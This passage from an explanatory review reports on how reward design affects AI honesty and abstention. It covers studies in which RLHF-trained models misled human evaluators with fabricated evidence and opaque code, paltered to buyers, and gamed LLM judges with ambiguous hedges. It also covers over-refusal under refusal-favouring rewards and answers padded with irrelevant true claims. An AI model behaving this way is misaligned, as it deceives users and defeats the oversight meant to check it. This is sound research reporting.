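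Leng and colleagues tested two remedies on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. One trains the reward model on examples with stated confidence, so that it gives higher scores to high confidence on good responses and to low confidence on bad ones. The other keeps the reward model unchanged and adjusts its score during training. If a response scores above the recent average, stating high confidence raises the reward, and if it scores below, stating high confidence lowers it. Both remedies improved calibration on six datasets and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary PPO. The second still depends on the reward model scoring responses accurately, so if the reward model overrates an invented biography, the adjustment rewards the policy for stating high confidence in it.

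GPT-4, a much larger model, changed in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots of its calibration on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it gave to its answers closely matched how often those answers were right, and afterwards they matched less well. The plots cover one model on one kind of question, and they can't show which part of the reward caused the change. They therefore don't support the more specific claim, in a summary of Vempala's talk (2025), that post-training destroys calibration by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

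### Answers that fool the people who check them

A model can also learn to argue more convincingly for a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind RLFH) measured how often people approved wrong answers before and after RLHF. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

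They trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two responses. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

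Then 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know which version of the model had produced each output. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
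|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were hardly more correct after training, so nearly all of the extra approval was unearned. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

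Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators in each setting made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. The evaluators also didn't try less hard after the training. They used the full three minutes on the questions with both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the change was barely significant (p = 0.049).

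The arguments show how the model misled the evaluators. Both versions of the model invented evidence. Before training, the inventions were often nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might start in favor of one answer and end in favor of the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and used plausible details, such as made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The model's programs also became harder to read after training, so the students relied more on running their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a student tried.

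As a control, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for correctness, based on the answer key or the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The control also separates the incentive to guess from the incentive to convince, because a reward for correct answers encourages guessing but here did little to make wrong answers more convincing.

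The control doesn't show that a better reward makes a model's explanations more honest, though. On the question-answering task, the reward didn't depend on the model's arguments, which were generally unconvincing. Evaluators therefore often chose "unsure", which partly explains why they approved fewer wrong answers. The programming result is more encouraging, since evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

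Some features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. The question-answering model had to pick one of two answers and defend it, so it couldn't express doubt or decline. The evaluators had little time to read a long passage, although Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that people often spend only about a minute on the public votes used to train and rank models. The programming model was rewarded for passing easy tests that imitate human checking, so that result is more about weak tests than human preferences. The models are small and date from 2023. A more capable model might gain more from solving the problem, or it might argue better for a wrong answer.

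They also tested whether a probe on the model's internal activations could detect the misleading programs. A similar probe had been nearly perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the model trained with ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. The method builds a probe from two short example exchanges rather than from labelled errors, so this failure doesn't rule out probes like those in *Features as Rewards*. But a probe that detects deliberately planted deception may miss the kind that ordinary training produces.

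### Misleading with true statements

A response can also mislead without a single false claim. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They measure four forms:

- **Empty rhetoric:** fluent, attractive language with no substance.
- **Weasel words:** vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "studies suggest it may help".
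- **Unverified claims:** assertions made without evidence.
- **Paltering:** true statements chosen to give a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risks.

Liang and colleagues' main experiment simulates a marketplace. A buyer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, while an AI assistant has the product records. They varied what the record for the cheapest product said about the feature, and compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the buyer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

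| What the record said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The second row shows confident fabrication, and the third shows the model contradicting a record it had been given. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF increases deception more when the truth is unknown. This holds in percentage points, since the rate rose by 64 points when the record gave no information about the feature and by 56 when the record listed the feature as absent. But the relative increase was larger when the feature was listed as absent, at nearly sixfold compared with fourfold.

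They also argue that the model still encodes the truth but no longer reports it. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. An index near 1 means the claims hardly depend on the beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, but this finding depends on how well the probabilities measure belief. RLHF can distort a model's probabilities, as it may have done in GPT-4, so some of the rise could come from a change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

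All four forms became more common in the marketplace. Liang and colleagues estimated the harm from each by using a regression to predict how good the buyer's final decision was from which forms appeared in the conversation. Each effect in the table is the change in the buyer's utility when one form is present and the other three stay the same, so a negative number means a worse decision.

| Form | Increase in frequency | Effect on the buyer before RLHF | Effect on the buyer after RLHF |
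|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |

The harm associated with each instance of paltering nearly doubled, while the harm associated with each unverified claim stayed about the same. Paltering also became more frequent, so its total harm grew even more. A regression can't show why the harm per instance rose. The trained model may have become better at choosing misleading truths, or it may have started using them more often when the product lacked the feature and buying it was a bigger mistake.

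The labels are also a weakness. OpenAI's o3-mini decided which forms appeared in each response. It matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's α was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The increases were also much smaller outside the marketplace. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 assistants, each form rose by about 8% to 10%. The marketplace is therefore closer to a worst case, in which the assistant's reward depends on pleasing a buyer who can't check what it says.

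### Why a penalty on false claims misses paltering

Suppose a buyer asks whether the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and the record lists it as 4K. The assistant could tell the truth ("No, it's 4K"), lie ("Yes, it's 8K"), or palter ("It has a very sharp picture, and it's the best price here"). If the record supports the remark about the picture, a claim-by-claim check rejects only the lie. The honest and paltering responses get the same factual score, although the second may leave the buyer believing that the television is 8K.

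If the reward also includes satisfaction, penalising false claims could make paltering more common. Say the model starts with a 60% chance of answering honestly, 20% of lying and 20% of paltering. The lie and the paltering each earn 2 points for satisfaction, the honest answer earns 0, and β is 1. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these probabilities:

| Reward | Honest answer | Lie | Paltering |
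|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Satisfaction | 17% | 42% | 42% |
| Satisfaction, minus 4 points for a false claim | 29% | 1% | 70% |

The penalty nearly eliminates the lie, but most of the lie's probability moves to paltering, because paltering now earns the most reward. The numbers are invented, and *Machine Bullshit* did not test a penalty on false claims, so we don't know how much this happens in practice. The penalty should work against unverified claims, since a checker can mark them as unsupported, but it would do little against empty rhetoric, which may contain nothing to check.

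A reward that catches paltering has to score what the response leaves out. The closest example is the completeness reward that Wu and colleagues used for long answers, which lowers an answer's score for leaving out relevant information that is in the source. BALTO's informativeness measure wouldn't work here, since it only counts claims, and a paltering response can contain many true ones. Even a completeness reward depends on whether its labellers notice the omission. If they see only the conversation, as the buyer does, a paltering response can look complete.

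## Can a reward teach a model to say it does not know?

Kalai and colleagues argue that if a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn the same reward, guessing never earns less than abstaining. The simplest remedy is a ternary reward, which is highest for a correct answer, lower for an abstention and lowest for a wrong answer. The gaps between these values determine how sure a model has to be before answering earns more, on average, than abstaining.

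### How sure does the model have to be?

Call the rewards c for a correct answer, a for abstaining and w for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p·c + (1 − p)·w, while abstaining always earns a. Answering therefore pays when

p > (a − w) / (c − w).

| Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
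| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

The first row is the usual reward for correct answers only. KnowRL uses the values in the fourth row, and the last row matches the 90% version of the test that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving the right year for Curie's second Nobel Prize. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, answering earns 0.2 on average, so the model should answer. With 2, 1 and −1, answering earns 0.8 on average and abstaining earns 1, so it should abstain.

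The formula assumes that the policy can estimate how likely it is to answer each question correctly. If it can't distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, its best strategy is to answer every question when its average accuracy is above the threshold and abstain on every question when it is below.

### Results with rewards of 1, 0 and −1

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained models with GRPO and rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark that pairs each factual question with web pages. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared each answer with a reference answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over CRAG and three benchmarks it wasn't trained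 on.

| Setting and reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieved documents, before training | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| With retrieved documents, binary | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| With retrieved documents, ternary | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| From memory, before training | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| From memory, binary | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| From memory, ternary | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |

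The binary reward eliminated abstention, and it also made wrong answers more common when the model answered from memory. The ternary reward cut wrong answers by more than half, both from memory and with documents. With documents, the ternary model's abstention rate was about 37 percentage points higher than the binary model's, and its rate of correct answers was about 8 points lower. If the two models have about the same knowledge, only about a fifth of the withheld answers would have been right.

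Accuracy rose above its starting level only when Llama had documents to read. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 38.6% to 37.6% with documents and from 22.7% to 18.6% without them. The benefit also seems to shrink as models get stronger. On CRAG, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones rose by 25.5 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only 10.9 points for a Qwen model with 32 billion.

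The clearest sign that the ternary model learned when to abstain comes from a set of hard CRAG questions that almost none of the tested methods answered correctly. It abstained on 84.5% of them and got the rest wrong, while the binary model got nearly all of them wrong.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for abstaining on questions it couldn't answer. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none was right, they rewarded abstaining on that question with 1 instead of 0. This lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model improved. DPO did much worse than GRPO and left 51.1% of answers wrong, even though its preference pairs favoured "I don't know" over a wrong answer on the questions the model couldn't answer.

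### Moving the threshold

If the formula describes what models learn, raising the reward for abstaining should make them abstain even on questions they are more likely to get right. Wei and colleagues tested three values of this reward on CRAG. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested four on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1 in every run. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding in the sources.

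| Model and test | Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| | 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| | 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 0.0% | 39.3% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 16.0% | 27.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 41.0% | 10.3% |
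| Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 46.4% |
| | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78.0% | 6.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Abstention rose with the threshold in all three models. On CRAG, raising the threshold from 50% to 75% increased abstention by 9.7 points and reduced correct answers by 6.1 points. If the model's other answers stayed the same, it would have been right on about 63% of the questions it newly declined to answer, which is in the range the formula predicts.

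On MedMCQA, neither model abstained when abstaining earned −0.5. This also fits the formula. Each question has four possible answers, so a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, and abstaining can't earn more than guessing on average.

Granite could only partly judge its chances of being right. It answers just under half of the questions correctly, so once the threshold reaches 50%, abstaining on everything earns a slightly higher reward than answering everything. At that threshold it abstained on 78% of questions and got about 71% of the rest right, so it had some ability to pick out the questions it could answer. At 65% it abstained on everything, including questions it had good odds of answering correctly.

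Qwen trained with a reward of 0.3 gave wrong answers 17.0 percentage points less often than the untrained model given the same "I don't know" option, but it also gave correct answers 17.4 points less often. Jha and colleagues describe this as a marked reduction in hallucination, but the trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by up to 10 points.

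Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their main measure also scores abstentions as 0, which favours the model trained with that reward. If abstentions earned half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The right threshold for abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which no benchmark can determine.

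### How GRPO treats an abstention

GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so whether training reinforces an abstention depends on the other responses. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the ternary rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The binary rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87.

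| Response | Advantage with ternary reward | Advantage with binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| Abstention | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.58 |

The binary reward penalises the abstention as much as an invented answer, whereas the ternary reward mildly reinforces it. This example contradicts Wei and colleagues' claim that training penalises abstention in any group that also contains a correct answer. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the group's mean reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group's size. An abstention therefore gets a negative advantage only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. In effect, GRPO uses the group to estimate the chance of being right and compares it with the 50% threshold.

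That estimate is crude when the group is small, and a second problem appears when the group has no correct answers. If a group has one abstention and three wrong answers, with rewards of 0, −1, −1 and −1, the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73, the same advantage a correct answer would get in its place.

Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help here. If it were −0.9 instead of 0, the abstention's reward would be much closer to the group's mean, but the standard deviation would shrink in proportion, so the advantage would still be +1.73. The value of the abstention reward affects the advantages only in groups that also contain a correct answer.

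### Abstention collapse

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of sampled responses containing only wrong answers and abstentions can push a model into abstaining on everything. The researchers sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of factual questions. Most of the groups that can change how often the model abstains were of this kind, so early training encourages abstention far more than it discourages it. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, it also learns to abstain on questions it could have answered.

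Once every response in every group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". They trained Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Its accuracy fell early in training at all three batch sizes, and at the smallest, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention.

Wei and colleagues used the same rewards and got a useful model, so collapse isn't inevitable. One likely reason is that their model could reason at length and read retrieved documents, while Gao and colleagues' model answered from memory, without written reasoning. Wei and colleagues' model got nearly half of the CRAG questions right before training, so more of its groups would have contained a correct answer.

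The opposite failure occurs when a model hardly ever abstains before training. On a set of mathematics problems, Granite answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, so its groups almost never contained an abstention to reinforce. Jha and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone left the rate at zero, though it raised accuracy to 66%. They then used supervised training to teach the model to abstain on problems it had got wrong. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 44.4% of the problems and got only 21.3% right. With a reward of 0, it abstained on 96.1%. A model that can solve two thirds of the problems should rarely have abstained at a threshold of 25%, so this looks more like collapse than good judgement, though the supervised stage had already caused much of the damage.

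### KARL's remedy

KARL varies the reward for abstaining by question. If at least one response in the group is correct, correct responses earn 1 and all others, including abstentions, earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. The group thus serves as a test of what the model can answer at that point in training.

This reward still encourages abstention in groups without a correct answer, so Gao and colleagues divide training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use KARL's reward and half use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The binary reward doesn't encourage abstention, because every response in a group without a correct answer earns 0. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

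| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL gave more correct answers than the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones, partly because it favors attempting an answer at a lower probability of being right. Suppose the other seven responses in a group all attempt an answer, each with probability p of being right. An abstention then earns 1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, and −1 otherwise. An attempt earns 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Attempting therefore has the higher expected reward when p is greater than (1 − p)⁷, which happens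 when p is above about 20%, compared with 50% for the ternary reward.

A lower threshold doesn't explain the whole improvement. The ternary reward maximises the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, yet KARL scored higher on this measure in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. The exception was Qwen on Natural Questions, where KARL scored 2.1 and the ternary reward 6.8. KARL also did less damage to other skills. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4% with the ternary reward, but only to 62.5% with KARL.

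The first stage needs both kinds of reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward there, abstention disappeared and did not return in the second stage, because there were no abstentions left to reinforce. When they used only KARL's reward throughout, Llama abstained on half of the questions and its accuracy was 36.0%. Using groups of four responses instead of eight also increased abstention, to 56.8%, because a smaller group is more likely to contain no correct answer even when the model could have given one.

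KARL also depends on hard training questions. When Gao and colleagues used it to train a model on questions the model already answered correctly about 90% of the time, the model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

### Errors in deciding what counts as "I don't know"

The threshold formula applies when the checker accepts every correct answer. If it accepts only a share s of them, an answer earns the reward for being correct with probability s·p, so p must be higher before answering earns more on average than abstaining. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and a checker that accepts 60% of correct answers, p must be above 83%. If the checker accepts less than half of correct answers, abstaining always earns more on average.

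This may be why Wei and colleagues' model collapsed when they replaced the language model that judged its answers with a simple rule-based checker. Such checkers often reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. The model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. Its hallucination rate was only 3.6%, so a low hallucination rate can be misleading when reported without accuracy.

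A language model used as a judge has a different weakness. Gao and colleagues found that if the judge alone decides whether a response is correct, wrong or an abstention, the model being trained learns to write ambiguous responses. For example, it could write that Curie's second prize may have come in 1911 but that it can't be certain. The judge might mark this as correct if 1911 is right and as an abstention if it is wrong, so the model avoids the penalty either way. Gao and colleagues prevented this by first using a program to count responses containing phrases such as "I don't know" as abstentions, and sending only the rest to the judge. A guess combined with a stock phrase then can't be marked correct, but the program would miss unusual hedges.

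### When refusing earns too much

If a reward favours refusal regardless of the question, a model can also learn to refuse questions it should answer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. These refusals concern safety rather than ignorance, but the incentive problem is similar.

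One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. A second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger vision-language model judged whether each trained model had completed the task or exploited the reward. For the smallest trained model, the judge classified 42.6% of responses as reward hacking with the first reward and 25.5% with the second. For the largest trained model, the rates were 18.3% and 11.9%. These rates include other kinds of exploitation, such as inventing visual details, so they don't measure over-refusal alone.

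Larger models exploited the reward less, but they still exploited it. With the reward for form alone, the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses worse than the ones that model gave before reinforcement learning. Questions on the border between harmless and risky made the problem worse in the smaller models, raising the 42.6% to 48.1%. The judge is a language model and may be wrong about some of these cases, but the pattern matches abstention training. In both, declining becomes the easiest way to earn the reward if the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer was possible.

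### Rewarding honest confidence

A ternary reward builds one confidence threshold for answering into the model, although a doctor and a quiz player may want different ones. A reward can instead train the model to state accurately how likely its answer is to be right. The user or developer can then choose the threshold.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward, which they call RLCR, is

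R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p · (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. For example, if that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

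Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods which rewarded only calibration have this flaw. They also show that the confidence penalty must have a limit, which the logarithmic score lacks. If that score replaced the Brier term, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would earn about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

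Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table also includes a model trained only for correct answers, with and without a separate classifier that estimates its confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

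| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR made the model much better calibrated and lowered its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. The model trained only for correct answers was 63% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it always claimed to be certain. This model's calibration on the other datasets was worse than before training. In a separate run on mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy.

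Most of this gain came from the reward, not from the instructions to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave those instructions to the model trained only for correctness, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 without the instructions. The separate classifier did nearly as well as RLCR but requires a second large model.

Good calibration doesn't necessarily make confidence useful for deciding when to abstain. A model that is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence on every question has no calibration error, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A better measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 50%. RLCR scored 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on the other datasets, while the model trained only for correctness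 scored 50% on both. Discarding RLCR's low-confidence answers would therefore remove many wrong answers, but also many right ones.

The model trained with RLCR also remained overconfident outside its training data. When it gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, though the excess was smaller than for the model trained only for correctness.

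Wei and colleagues object that a perfectly calibrated model still hallucinates if it always answers. The objection applies when an application hides the model's confidence or a reader ignores it. But a wrong answer marked "10% sure" isn't presented as reliable, and a program can replace it with "I don't know". Wei and colleagues compare the design of the two methods but don't test them against each other.

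### Separating confidence from accuracy

Later work builds on the same Brier reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence the model states during its reasoning to the confidence it states in its final answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue instead that one combined reward makes accuracy and calibration compete.

In the paper that introduced DCPO, training Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO on mathematics raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made it more overconfident. RLCR corrected much of this, but its accuracy on a set of competition problems was noticeably lower than with GRPO. DCPO rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward affects only its own tokens, so a penalty for overconfidence can't directly weaken the reasoning that led to a correct answer.

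DCPO also uses a steadier target for confidence. If five of eight responses to a problem are correct, the Brier reward pushes the confidence in each response towards 1 if that response is correct and towards 0 if it is wrong. DCPO also takes into account the group's average accuracy of 0.625, which is a better estimate of how likely the model is to solve the problem.

Ma and colleagues report that, across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. DCPO's calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model. This is reasonable evidence that separating the rewards helps with mathematics, although Damani and colleagues lost far less accuracy with RLCR in their own experiments.

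Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. The proof concerns training updates, while the result for RLCR concerns the best possible policy, so the two don't contradict each other. But Ma and colleagues treat accuracy as fixed when they calculate the update for calibration. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy, and including this effect could weaken or remove the conflict.

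## Do the gains in factuality hold up, and what do they cost?

The obvious factuality reward for a long answer is precision, the share of its claims that are true. A model can game this reward in two ways. It can say less, since one safe claim is easier to get right than fifty, or it can fill the answer with true statements that nobody asked for. Researchers have run into both problems, and their remedies have side effects of their own.

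### True but beside the point

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason at length before answering factual questions. Their method, now usually called FactGRPO, first appeared in August 2025. They fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers to 3,000 questions, then applied a variant of GRPO with the reward

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W.

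T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that a web search supports. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format earns −1. To count the claims, Chen and colleagues used a faster version of VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims and looks each one up. Their version takes under five seconds per answer, down from two minutes.

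They added the relevance term after an early version of the model began using the second shortcut. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The table shows what each term did, averaged over six benchmarks. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the original model.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | True claims per answer | Comparisons won |
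|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. With relevance added to the reward, precision still rose by 23.1 points, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers in 54.4% of comparisons. The second reward produced the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate, so precision and claim counts can't reveal this kind of failure.

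The model in the last row made 88% more true claims than the original model, but its win rate again fell below half. This happened because, with λ at 0.1, tripling the number of true claims adds about 0.11 to the reward, slightly more than the 0.1 for winning the comparison.

Even with λ at 0, a model can raise its reward by padding an answer. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 10 of them true. The precision term is 10/21, or 0.48. If the model adds 20 true statements about something else, the term rises to 30/41, or 0.73, and the model loses at most 0.1 on relevance. The 54.4% win rate suggests that the model didn't exploit this heavily in the original experiment, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

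Chen and colleagues also tried DPO on pairs chosen for precision. It reached almost the same precision as GRPO (67.8%) but won only 37.8% of comparisons. Most of the gap in win rate between the two methods seems to come from the relevance term, since GRPO without it won only 43.5%. No human checked any of these results. The final evaluation also used VeriScore, although with different models inside it, so some of the gain could reflect quirks of the tool.

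### Saying less

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind *Two Birds with One Stone*) trained two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reward was 1 if a checker supported every claim in a long answer and 0 otherwise. They expected this to encourage the first shortcut, giving short answers, so they added a penalty for low information density. An answer that covered only the question lost 0.2, one with some extra information lost 0.1, and a comprehensive one lost nothing.

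The models still said less. The figures in the table are the average number of claims per answer multiplied by the share that were true or false. They cover Wang and colleagues' preferred version of the method, which also checks a summary of the model's reasoning.

| Model and test | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, supplied documents | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
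| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact questions | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, supplied documents | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact questions | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

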